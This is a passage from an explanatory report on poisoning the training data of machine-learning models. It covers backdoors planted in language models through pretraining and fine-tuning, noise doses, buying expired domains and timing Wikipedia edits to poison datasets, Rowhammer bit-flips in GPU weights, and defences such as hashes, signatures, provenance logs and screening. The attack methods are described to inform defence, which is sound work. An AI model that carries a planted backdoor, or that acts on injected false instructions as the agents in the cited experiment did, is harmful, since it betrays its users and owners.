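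The experiment therefore left open whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive everything a developer does afterwards. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it can. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then trained the models in three further stages on clean data. When the largest model was then given 32 attempts at each test prompt, it took the attacker's chosen action at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and on 10.5 per cent with the other.

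Hu and colleagues still saw some of the effect when they cut the corrupted share of the training data to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens. That is suggestively close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier experiment, but they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of corrupted tokens or their share of the data matters.

### Why this is not a measure of general decline

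The poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia on eight standard benchmarks, and its scores ranged from one point below the clean model's to 0.6 points above. In the later experiment, the poisoned 4-billion models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3 per cent. So 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, but these results don't show how many would make a model worse for ordinary users, which is what model erosion requires.

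Accounts of the research often blur the difference between planting a backdoor and worsening a model's overall performance. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, a feature for the trade site ITPro, puts "fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM" under the headline. The article correctly calls this result a backdoor, but it also describes attacks that worsen overall performance, and a reader could easily apply the number to both. A research paper, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), describes an earlier gibberish attack, which worked at a dose of 0.001 per cent, as meant to impair the model's "overall functionality", although that attack also needed a trigger. The attack's usual name, "denial of service", probably adds to the confusion.

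The confusion may have practical consequences. This is presumably the experiment that encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers, but it did not test whether buggy code makes a model worse in general.

### Why general damage depends on the share

In indiscriminate poisoning, false examples have to compete with true ones. Take a group of letters so alike that the insurer's model can't tell them apart, and suppose that a share *p* of them carry the same wrong label. The model gives the right department a probability *q*. Under the usual penalty, its average loss on the group is

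−[(1 − p) × log q + p × log(1 − q)]

and this is smallest when q = 1 − p. If 2 per cent of the labels are false, the model settles on 98 per cent for the right department and goes on choosing it. Its first choice changes only when more than half of the group is false.

The damage therefore depends on the share of false labels within a group of similar inputs. An attacker who spreads 2,000 false labels over all 100,000 letters changes few decisions. But if the attacker concentrates them in a group of 3,000 letters of one kind, two-thirds of that group's labels are false, and the model misroutes that kind of letter.

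A trigger is the extreme case because it appears nowhere in the clean data. Every example that contains it is poisoned, so *p* is 1 however much other text the developer adds. This account is idealised and doesn't explain why 100 documents failed, but it does explain why more clean data dilutes general poisoning and does little against a backdoor. It also explains why an attacker can't cause general damage with only a few poisoned examples by choosing a common word as the trigger, since clean examples containing the word would dilute the poisoned ones.

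An attacker can do more damage with carefully chosen examples than with random errors. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed this in 2012 for support vector machines, a type of small classifier, by calculating which false examples would raise the model's error most. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) sharply lowered the performance of simulated robots by altering a small fraction of their fine-tuning data, though in the main experiments the attacker knew the model's weights. Someone who leaves text on the public web for an unknown developer to collect can't make such calculations precisely.

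### What random noise does to a language model

Researchers have rarely measured how a language model's general quality falls as the share of corrupted training data rises. When they have, they have mostly corrupted the data with random tokens and tested small models, because each level of corruption requires another training run.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million weights) on text containing 1, 5 or 20 per cent random tokens. Their main measure was loss on clean text, which is the average penalty for errors in predicting the next token. Loss rose by 0.2 per cent with 5 per cent random tokens and by about 1 per cent with 20 per cent. On four text classification tests, the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2 per cent and the one trained with the most noise averaged 71.3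 per cent. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so the model learned little from them.

More predictable noise may do more harm. When Ru and colleagues drew the 5 per cent of noise from a narrow band of tokens, the loss on clean text was lower than with fully random noise, but the average score on the four tests fell to 69.8 per cent. The drop appeared with a very simple classifier on top of the model, but not with a slightly more complex one. An owner who watches only the loss could still choose the model that scores worse on the tests.

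The choice of test matters even more in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The study's aim was to protect models from noise, but its results for unprotected models also show how performance changes with the amount of noise. The models had 1 billion weights. In the first test below, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity is better. In the second, PIQA, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

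| Share of random text | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Accuracy on PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 62.7% |
| 5% | 130.0 | 62.6% |
| 10% | 141.8 | 61.7% |
| 15% | 159.7 | 61.6% |

With 15 per cent noise in the training data, perplexity rose by 40 per cent, but accuracy on the two-answer test fell by 1.1 points, about as much as some of these scores varied between identical runs. A defender using only that test would probably have accepted the model.

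Much of the harm comes from losing the clean text that the noise replaces. In the smaller models of 160 million weights, Guo and colleagues replaced whole sequences of text with noise, so a model with 50 per cent noise trained on half as much real text. Doubling the length of training made up for most of this. A model trained for 20,000 steps at 50 per cent noise reached a loss of 3.656, against 3.627 for a clean model trained for 10,000 steps on about the same amount of real text. A clean model trained for 20,000 steps reached 3.506. Halving the amount of real text therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the 0.150 gap between the two longer runs.

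Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put the relation into a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *Q* the share of samples that are clean. The other letters are constants estimated from 63 training runs of a small language model, with 0 to 50 per cent of the samples corrupted. Each corrupted sample had half of its tokens replaced with random ones.

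They found a γ of about 0.40 and conclude that language models withstand moderate corruption because even a damaged sample carries some useful information. The claim that models withstand moderate corruption holds, since their constants imply that at 10 billion training tokens, corrupting 10 per cent of the samples raises the loss by only about 0.2 per cent, and corrupting half raises it by about 1.4 per cent.

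For this task, corrupting a tenth of the samples does about as much harm as deleting them. The middle term of the formula can be rewritten as B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, and the estimates of γ and β are both about 0.40, so the amount of useful data is close to D × Q. In a separate set of runs on translation, γ was 0.17 and β was 0.25, so the damaged samples kept some of their value.

This is mostly reassuring for a defender. If random corruption acts like missing data, the developer can offset it by collecting more data, and an attacker has to corrupt more data in proportion as the whole dataset grows.

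### When noise makes training collapse

Enough noise can also make a training run collapse, meaning that the loss rises sharply and stays high. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and counted the collapses. They chose the most disruptive noise they had found, a handful of tokens inserted repeatedly. In models with 540 million weights, no run collapsed at 30 per cent noise and every run did at 70 per cent. Deeper models were more fragile, and one with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights collapsed in 15 per cent of runs at only 5 per cent noise.

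Collapse is unlikely to help an attacker who wants slow decline, because the developer sees it on the training chart before anyone uses the model. Zhang and colleagues also give a way to diagnose its cause. The largest attention score rises past about 1,800 in unstable settings with noisy data, but past about 4,000 when the learning rate is too high. A standard adjustment to the model's attention layers prevented every collapse, even at 70 per cent noise, but the surviving runs were still worse on clean text than runs without noise.

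### Wrong answers and buggy code

Saboteurs are more likely to plant plausible errors than random tokens, but there is less evidence about the effect of plausible errors. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers wrong. Performance fell steeply once more than half the answers were wrong, roughly as expected when true and false labels compete.

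Their findings on smaller doses are hard to use. They call the damage from 10 to 25 per cent wrong answers dramatic in the abstract but insignificant in the results section. They also report that most models fine-tuned with only 10 per cent wrong answers did worse than the original GPT-4o, but they did not fine-tune a model on only correct answers for comparison. Fine-tuning can lower scores even without poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on clean examples, its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 50 per cent, while a version with 100 poisoned examples scored 75 per cent. An owner who compares a fine-tuned model only with the original may blame an attacker for a decline caused by the owner's training.

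Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how a model's overall skill changes as the share of buggy code, the material that Poison Fountain supplies, grows in its training data. The closest work, *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), covers individual bugs. It reports that code models often reproduce a bug rather than its correction, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviews 114 papers on defects in code models and their training data. It lists an open need for controlled attribution, meaning experiments that tie a particular flaw in the data to a particular flaw in the output.

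### Doses compared

| Attacker's objective | Dose | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model trained from scratch (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents at every size tested; 0.00016% of the largest model's data | Nothing on ordinary tests |
| Backdoor that survives later clean training (Hu, Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% for a strong effect, with some effect at 0.0005% | Nothing on ordinary tests |
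| Backdoor added in fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 examples, in sets of 1,000 to 100,000 | Normal behaviour without the trigger |
| General decline through random text (Ru and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | 5 to 20% for a small effect | Higher loss and perplexity; little or no change on some benchmarks |
| Collapse of a training run (Zhang and colleagues) | Between 30 and 70% in a small model; 5% in a fragile one | An obvious jump in loss during training |
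| Decline in one field through wrong answers in fine-tuning (Ouyang and colleagues) | More than 50% for a steep fall; unclear at 10 to 25% | Lower scores on questions from that field |
| General decline through buggy code | No published measurement | Unknown |

### Could a small volunteer campaign make a large model worse?

Poisoned web pages almost certainly cannot damage a model's general performance if it trains on web data at the scale typical today. In part of their work, Zhang and colleagues imitate a training run of 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Meta's Llama 3. If 1,000 websites each got 1,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens past every filter and into such a run, they would supply 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.011 per cent of the data. The campaign would need about 450 million documents to reach 5 per cent, the share at which random noise had a barely visible effect on the small models.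 A server can easily generate that many pages, but the developer would also have to crawl and keep them all.

Even a far more ambitious attack would corrupt too little data to damage a model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who timed edits to Wikipedia well could alter up to 6.5 per cent of its text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical public training set. If the corrupted text is merely wasted, the effect is like losing one document in 370.

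All the measurements of general decline in models trained from scratch used meaningless noise, which is the weak point in this argument. Plausible buggy code may do more harm per token, because a model can learn from it. But the imagined campaign's code would have to be about 450 times as harmful per token to match 5 per cent random noise, and no published work suggests a difference that large.

The same campaign could do real damage to a model's reliability on a narrow subject. Suppose a little-used programming language accounts for 50 million of the 15 trillion tokens. About 30,000 poisoned documents would match the amount of genuine text on it while making up only 0.0003 per cent of the whole dataset. The model could become unreliable in that language without any visible change in its average scores. The medical misinformation experiment described under acceptance testing raises the same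 problem. Small fine-tuning sets are similarly exposed, since 10 per cent of 6,000 examples is only 600. Volunteers who agreed on a trigger could also try to plant a backdoor, which needs far fewer documents, but ordinary users would never notice it unless the trigger appeared in their own work.

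## Recording where data and models came from and proving them unchanged

A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find by reading, but an owner with a trusted record of the data can detect a change of any size, even one altered label in 100,000, by comparing the data with that record. The comparison detects only changes made after the record was created, so data that was already bad when the owner recorded it will still pass.

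### How hashes, signatures and logs work

A program computes a cryptographic hash by cutting a file into blocks and mixing them one after another into a value of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the result is 64 characters long whether the file holds one word or a million photographs. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

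The owner computes the file's hash while the file is trustworthy, stores it separately, and compares it with a newly computed hash before each use. The hash is stored separately because if an attacker can replace both it and the file, the new file will pass the check. A hash also can't show who changed a file, when, or by how much.

A digital signature ties the file to the holder of a key. The signer has two linked keys, one kept secret and one made public. A program hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then hash the file again and use the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed or if somebody signed it with a different private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, though that could be a thief who stole the key. Users need further evidence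 to identify the key's owner, usually a certificate from an authority that has checked the owner's identity.

An append-only log is a list that people can add to but can't quietly rewrite. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

h₃ = hash(entry 3, h₂)

h₄ = hash(entry 4, h₃)

Altering entry 3 changes h₃, so h₄ and every later hash no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the owner should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor. The log then proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the auditor received that hash. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that people logged everything they did.

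### A worked record for one dataset

The insurer's record for its 100,000 letters might look like this. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Date (2026) | Source or change | Hash of the data | Hash of the previous entry | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 January | 100,000 letters exported from the mail system, received in 2025 | a41c | none | Mail administrator |
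| 2 | 2 February | Contractor's labels added, in 40 batches of 2,500 | 7be0 | c93d | Contractor's manager |
| 3 | 9 February | 310 duplicate letters removed by a script, version 1.2 | e25f | 08b1 | First engineer |
| 4 | 16 February | 10,000 letters moved to a separate test file | 5d17 (training), b80a (test) | 94ea | Second engineer |
| 5 | 11 May | Clerks' corrections to 1,140 training labels merged | 31f6 (training) | d072 | Head of the mail room |

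The full entries would also record the script, the reason for each change, and the labeller and time for every label. The test file needs its own hash because it is part of the baseline.

Before a training run in June, the training program hashes the training file and compares the result with 31f6. If somebody has changed labels in storage since 11 May, the hashes differ and the run stops. But if somebody changed them in April, whoever merged the clerks' corrections in May would have hashed and signed the altered file, and every later check would pass. Before each authorised change, as well as before training, people therefore have to check the file against the last entry.

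A record can also reduce the work of responding to a change. If the insurer hashed each of the 40 batches separately, a mismatch in one would mean rereading only its 2,500 letters, which takes about 21 hours instead of 833. With a trusted copy of the labels stored elsewhere, a computer could list the altered ones in seconds. The copy is also worth keeping because it can be used to restore the original labels, which a hash can't do.

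None of this would catch a contractor who supplied false labels from the start, because the hash in entry 2 would match those labels. Entry 2 would still show which supplier and batch the labels came from, which helps trace a fault to its source.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

Datasets gathered from the web have rarely had records this good. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an attacker could exploit the lack of good records.

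For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, publishers of many image datasets distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. The images at those addresses can change while the list stays the same. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this so that users train on images the publisher never saw.

The attacker needs control of some of the addresses and can get it by buying expired domains. An owner who stops paying for a domain name loses it, and anyone can then buy it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale.

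| Dataset (year) | Images, millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Only a kind that attackers can fool |
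| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Already present, seldom checked |
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Already present, seldom checked |

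At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy lapsed domains hosting 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000.

The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's images on the six domains and those images made up at least half of the visitor's requests. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

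They then tested the damage on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the data, made a model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as obscene more than 90 per cent of the time. Both attacks are targeted, and replacing so few images wouldn't make a model worse in general. But an attacker can concentrate the damage on one subject by choosing domains based on their images' captions.

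Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC-3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. There was no sign that anyone had bought domains to poison either dataset.

### What it costs to check every image

The proposed defence is for the publisher to hash each picture on the day of collection and store the hash beside the picture's web address. The user's download program hashes whatever arrives and discards it if the two hashes differ. Someone who buys the domain can't make a different picture with the same hash, so the worst they can do is make pictures disappear from the dataset.

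Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The team also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to check hashes. Their survey of earlier practice found hashes that gave little protection. PubFig and FaceScrub already published hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. One version of LAION-5B had hashes of only each image's address and caption, so they would stay valid if someone replaced the image. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

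Hash checks also reject harmless pictures, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode them. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who enforced the hashes would discard 1.8 million pictures, presumably nearly all of them harmless, which is a false alarm rate of about 62 per cent. The expired domains that an attacker could have used held about 34,000 pictures.

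Checking pictures with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But attackers can craft a poisoned picture that has the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence. An easier compromise might be to discard a changed picture only if its domain has also changed hands, which is the test they used in their own search. It would miss an attacker who hacked a site or had owned it all along. A user who can store the data would do better to obtain the original files from someone who saved them and check those against the hashes.

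### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Developers who want Wikipedia's text use its official snapshots, since the site forbids crawling the live pages. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. An attacker could therefore make a false edit to an article shortly before it was copied. Volunteers might remove the edit soon after, but the snapshot would keep it permanently.

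Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They used public records to predict when the snapshot would reach each article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and to measure how long volunteers took to undo bad edits. About a third of the reversals took more than an hour. Combining the two gave the estimate already mentioned, that 6.5 per cent of English articles could be poisoned. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and 22 of 35 were easier to poison than English. The calculation ignores blocked accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, so an attacker would probably not reach these shares in practice.

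Hashes don't help here, because the false text was on the page when Wikipedia copied it. Two defences change when Wikipedia copies articles or releases the snapshot. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours and moderators took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, a false edit would be live for only about 2.5 of those hours, and the snapshot would miss it about nine times in ten (1 − 2.5/24 = 0.896). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Both defences depend on moderators recognising bad edits, and they may miss a subtle one on a page that few people read.

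General crawls of the web are even harder to protect because they have no trusted first copy to hash and no moderator. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison more sites. They also want dataset publishers to put their lists and hashes in public append-only logs, so that a dishonest or hacked publisher couldn't give different users different versions.

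### What governments ask for

Official advice has taken up most of these ideas. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with two other American agencies and the cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends a record much like the insurer's:

- a signed, append-only ledger of where the data came from and how it has changed
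- hashes to check data in storage and after transfer
- a signature on the original data, and on each revision by the person who made it
- a check of the database's certificate at every training run, with the run abandoned and the whole database audited if the check fails

The sheet also recommends signature methods that future quantum computers couldn't break. It says owners sometimes need to delete old material, which conflicts with keeping a ledger that nobody may erase. The insurer could keep its data outside the ledger, so that it can delete the letter and record the deletion in the ledger.

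Its advice on suppliers is weaker. It says buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier who never checked could honestly sign one. Its suggestion that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results is more useful. The sheet also advises organisations that can't check data crawled from the open web not to use it until there is some infrastructure for trusting it.

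In March 2026, agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States issued a revised guide to AI supply chains, with Australia leading the work. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the Australian agency's list of changes, includes new advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing model performance. The guide itself, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, describes quarantine as putting the data on an isolated system and scanning it automatically for malicious content and poisoning. Staff move the data to internal systems only after it passes.

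Provenance and quarantine address changes made at different times. A hash can reveal changes made after the publisher computed it, but NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication. Quarantine gives the buyer a chance to find those earlier changes, though the screening methods it depends on often miss poisoned data. The guide also tells owners to keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved, and to protect the reference data they test against.

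### Signed models

A model usually consists of several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool hashes each file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. If any file is replaced, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

The tools became usable in 2025. In April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free signing library made with the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's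 site for sharing datasets and models. In 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a guide that sets out levels of maturity for companies adopting signing.

Nobody seems to have counted how many public models are signed. Hugging Face supported signed changes but had no stated policy on signing when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. Ordinary software has had signing tools for much longer, yet *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.6 per cent of 5.87 billion recorded code changes. Developers who care about security account for a disproportionate share of that figure. Model publishers have had signing tools for only a year or two and are unlikely to do better.

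A signature helps only if users check whose it is. PoisonGPT's creators could have signed their edited model as "EleuterAI" with a valid signature. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore makes users enter the identity they expect, but someone who copies the misspelled name from the download page would still be fooled.

A valid signature shows that a model is the one its developers signed. Google describes the purpose of signing as verifying that a model in use is exactly the one its developers created, but if an insider swaps the weights before signing, the altered model will carry the company's valid signature. OpenSSF points out that nothing on model-sharing sites indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train.

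### Bills of materials, and proof of what a model learned from

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of a model's ingredients, including its datasets, the model it was adapted from, its licence and its software. It would let the insurer quickly check whether its chatbot depends on a dataset newly reported as poisoned.

Most public models come with too little information to show where they and their data came from. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to build a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, based on the model's public page. Every bill had the required basic structure, which is the minimum needed to identify a model, but information on limitations, responsible use and other AI-specific matters was often weak or missing. The study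 measures what publishers document, not how many write such bills themselves. An earlier count, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that only 14 per cent of 159,000 Hugging Face models disclosed their training datasets.

Even a complete bill of materials doesn't prove what a model was trained on, because a publisher can list a clean dataset and train on another. Erfan and colleagues describe four research systems that try to provide evidence. AIBoMGen writes and signs the bill during training and includes hashes of the data. The other three, Atlas (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue), Laminator and AICert, rely on protected hardware that is meant to resist tampering even by the people running the machine. In AICert, for example, the hardware produces a proof that links the training settings, the dataset hashes and the resulting model.

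Evidence of this kind would expose the swap that Banerjee and Aarne worry about, because a model trained elsewhere would have no proof linking it to the approved data. But the system has to be set up before training starts, so it can't help with models that already exist. For those, the owner could in principle repeat the training and compare hashes, a method the eight-country guide recommends under the name "reproducible builds". This works best for small models, because repeating a large training run costs as much as the first one and rarely gives identical weights. Processors working in parallel add up numbers in slightly different orders, and even the smallest resulting difference in the weights changes the hash.

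Proofs of training data are still mainly a research topic, and leading developers don't appear to publish them with their models. Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable data records and tamper-proof logs. But they consider data auditing and the security of AI infrastructure "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that the market will pay to develop them.

### Signed and still wrong

A signature can make bad data look better than it is. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on AI agents, although the signed files were lists of requirements, not datasets. One agent read a task, wrote down the requirements, signed the list and passed it to others. When the attacker inserted a false line into the text before the signing step, agents running on gpt-oss-20b ended up taking an unsafe action in 63.9 per cent of cases, up from 11.1 per cent. The false line corrupted every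 list, but every signature was valid. The paper concludes that somebody must check the content before signing it, or take it only from an authenticated source.

The same goes for the insurer's contractor, and for any insider with the right to change data. They can add a false entry under their own name without breaking the log. Requiring a second signature from someone who has reread a sample of the data would make this riskier for them. If 2,000 of 100,000 labels were false, a random sample of 200 would contain at least one about 98 per cent of the time. If only 20 were false, it would do so about 4 per cent of the time, so a second signature would rarely catch a small, targeted change.

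### Weights that change in memory

An owner normally checks the hash of a model file when loading it. The weights then sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), perhaps for weeks, and changes to them there do not alter the file on disk.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated an attack on model weights in memory using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid repeated access to one row of memory cells makes nearby cells leak charge until a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or the reverse. The researchers found eight weak spots where this happened in an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. They then ran five image classifiers on it, moving each model around in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time. In the worst of 50 attempts, the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent with one weak spot and 0.02 per cent with another. Random guessing among the test's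 1,000 categories would score 0.1 per cent.

One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. These models kept each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent, or power of two. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 generally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than the weights around it. Flips in the bits that hold a number's finer digits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

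The attack required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the memory's error correction switched off, which is the default on this GPU model. Two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no bit flips. A fall in accuracy to almost zero is also a poor way to erode confidence slowly, since users would notice within minutes and reloading the file would repair the weights. But a smaller loss is possible. When the attacker used one of the weak spots and stopped after two attempts, the five models lost an average of 20 per cent of their original accuracy.

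The remedy in 2025 was to switch on error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. *GPUHammer* reported that ECC takes up about 6.5 per cent of memory and causes a slowdown of 3 to 10 per cent. NVIDIA also advised customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

That is no longer enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the first attack, on four models of NVIDIA workstation GPU. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16 bytes of memory. ECC detects two but can't repair them, and three can go undetected. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, the attack caused an error that disabled the GPU about once an hour. Lin and colleagues also found one silent error and used it to take full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker alter far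 more than one weight. They saw no flips on the newer GPUs they tested, or on those with the HBM memory common in large data centres.

NVIDIA's revised advice, relayed in August 2026 by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, is to combine ECC with hardware isolation between the GPU and the host's memory, review who shares a GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Lin and colleagues warn that this monitoring has gaps. The counter of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and a silent error doesn't trigger the hardware's replacement of faulty rows, so it leaves no trace there. An owner can also recompute a checksum of the weights in memory at intervals, a defence listed in *GPUHammer*, which would extend the file check to the copy of the model that is answering users.

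## Screening data before training

Hashes and signatures can't reveal labels that were false from the start, so the insurer has to check the data itself for them, ideally before training a model on it. Programs can do much of this screening, but most published detectors are designed to find backdoors and often miss the scattered errors that make a model worse overall.

The table lists the main methods roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

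| Method | Evidence it uses | General corruption | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate and source counts | Copies, sizes, dates and origins | Yes, if it is concentrated | Yes, if they are concentrated |
| Outlier and label-disagreement tests | Distance from similar items; a model's own guess at the label | Yes, if false labels are scattered | Rarely |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Patterns inside a model trained on the data | Only errors that share a pattern | Yes, the purpose of the method |
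| Language models as judges | The content of each item | Yes, if the error is recognisable | Only if the text looks suspicious |
| Training with and without a batch | Change in accuracy | Yes, the purpose of the method | No |

### Why most flags are wrong when bad data is rare

A detector's catch rate is the share of bad items that it flags. The people who review the flags care more about precision, the share of flags that are right, which also depends on how common bad items are:

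precision = (c × b) / [c × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here *c* is the catch rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of items that are bad.

Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of bad items and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. If 2,000 of the insurer's 100,000 labels are false, the filter flags 1,980 false labels and 98 correct ones, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. If the same filter screens 100 million web documents, of which 250 are bad, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the dose experiment, it flags about 248 bad documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 400 is right. Reviewing them at a minute each takes about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person, and the attacker wants to cause this kind of waste.

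For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.00025 per cent, or one clean document in 400,000. None of the tests described below used enough clean items to show that a detector can reach that rate.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognise bad data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional inspectors looked for poisoned examples. The inspectors missed over 86 per cent of the examples in which the attacker had subtly altered the content but left the label correct.

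### Grouping flags by source

Reviewers can save most of those hours by sorting the flags by website before reading any. If the 100 million documents come from 100,000 websites with 1,000 documents each, a clean site gets one false flag on average, and few get more than four or five. The reviewer's findings then depend on how many sites the attacker has spread the 250 documents across.

| Websites the attacker uses | Flags on each | What the reviewer faces |
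|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 249 | One site far above all the others |
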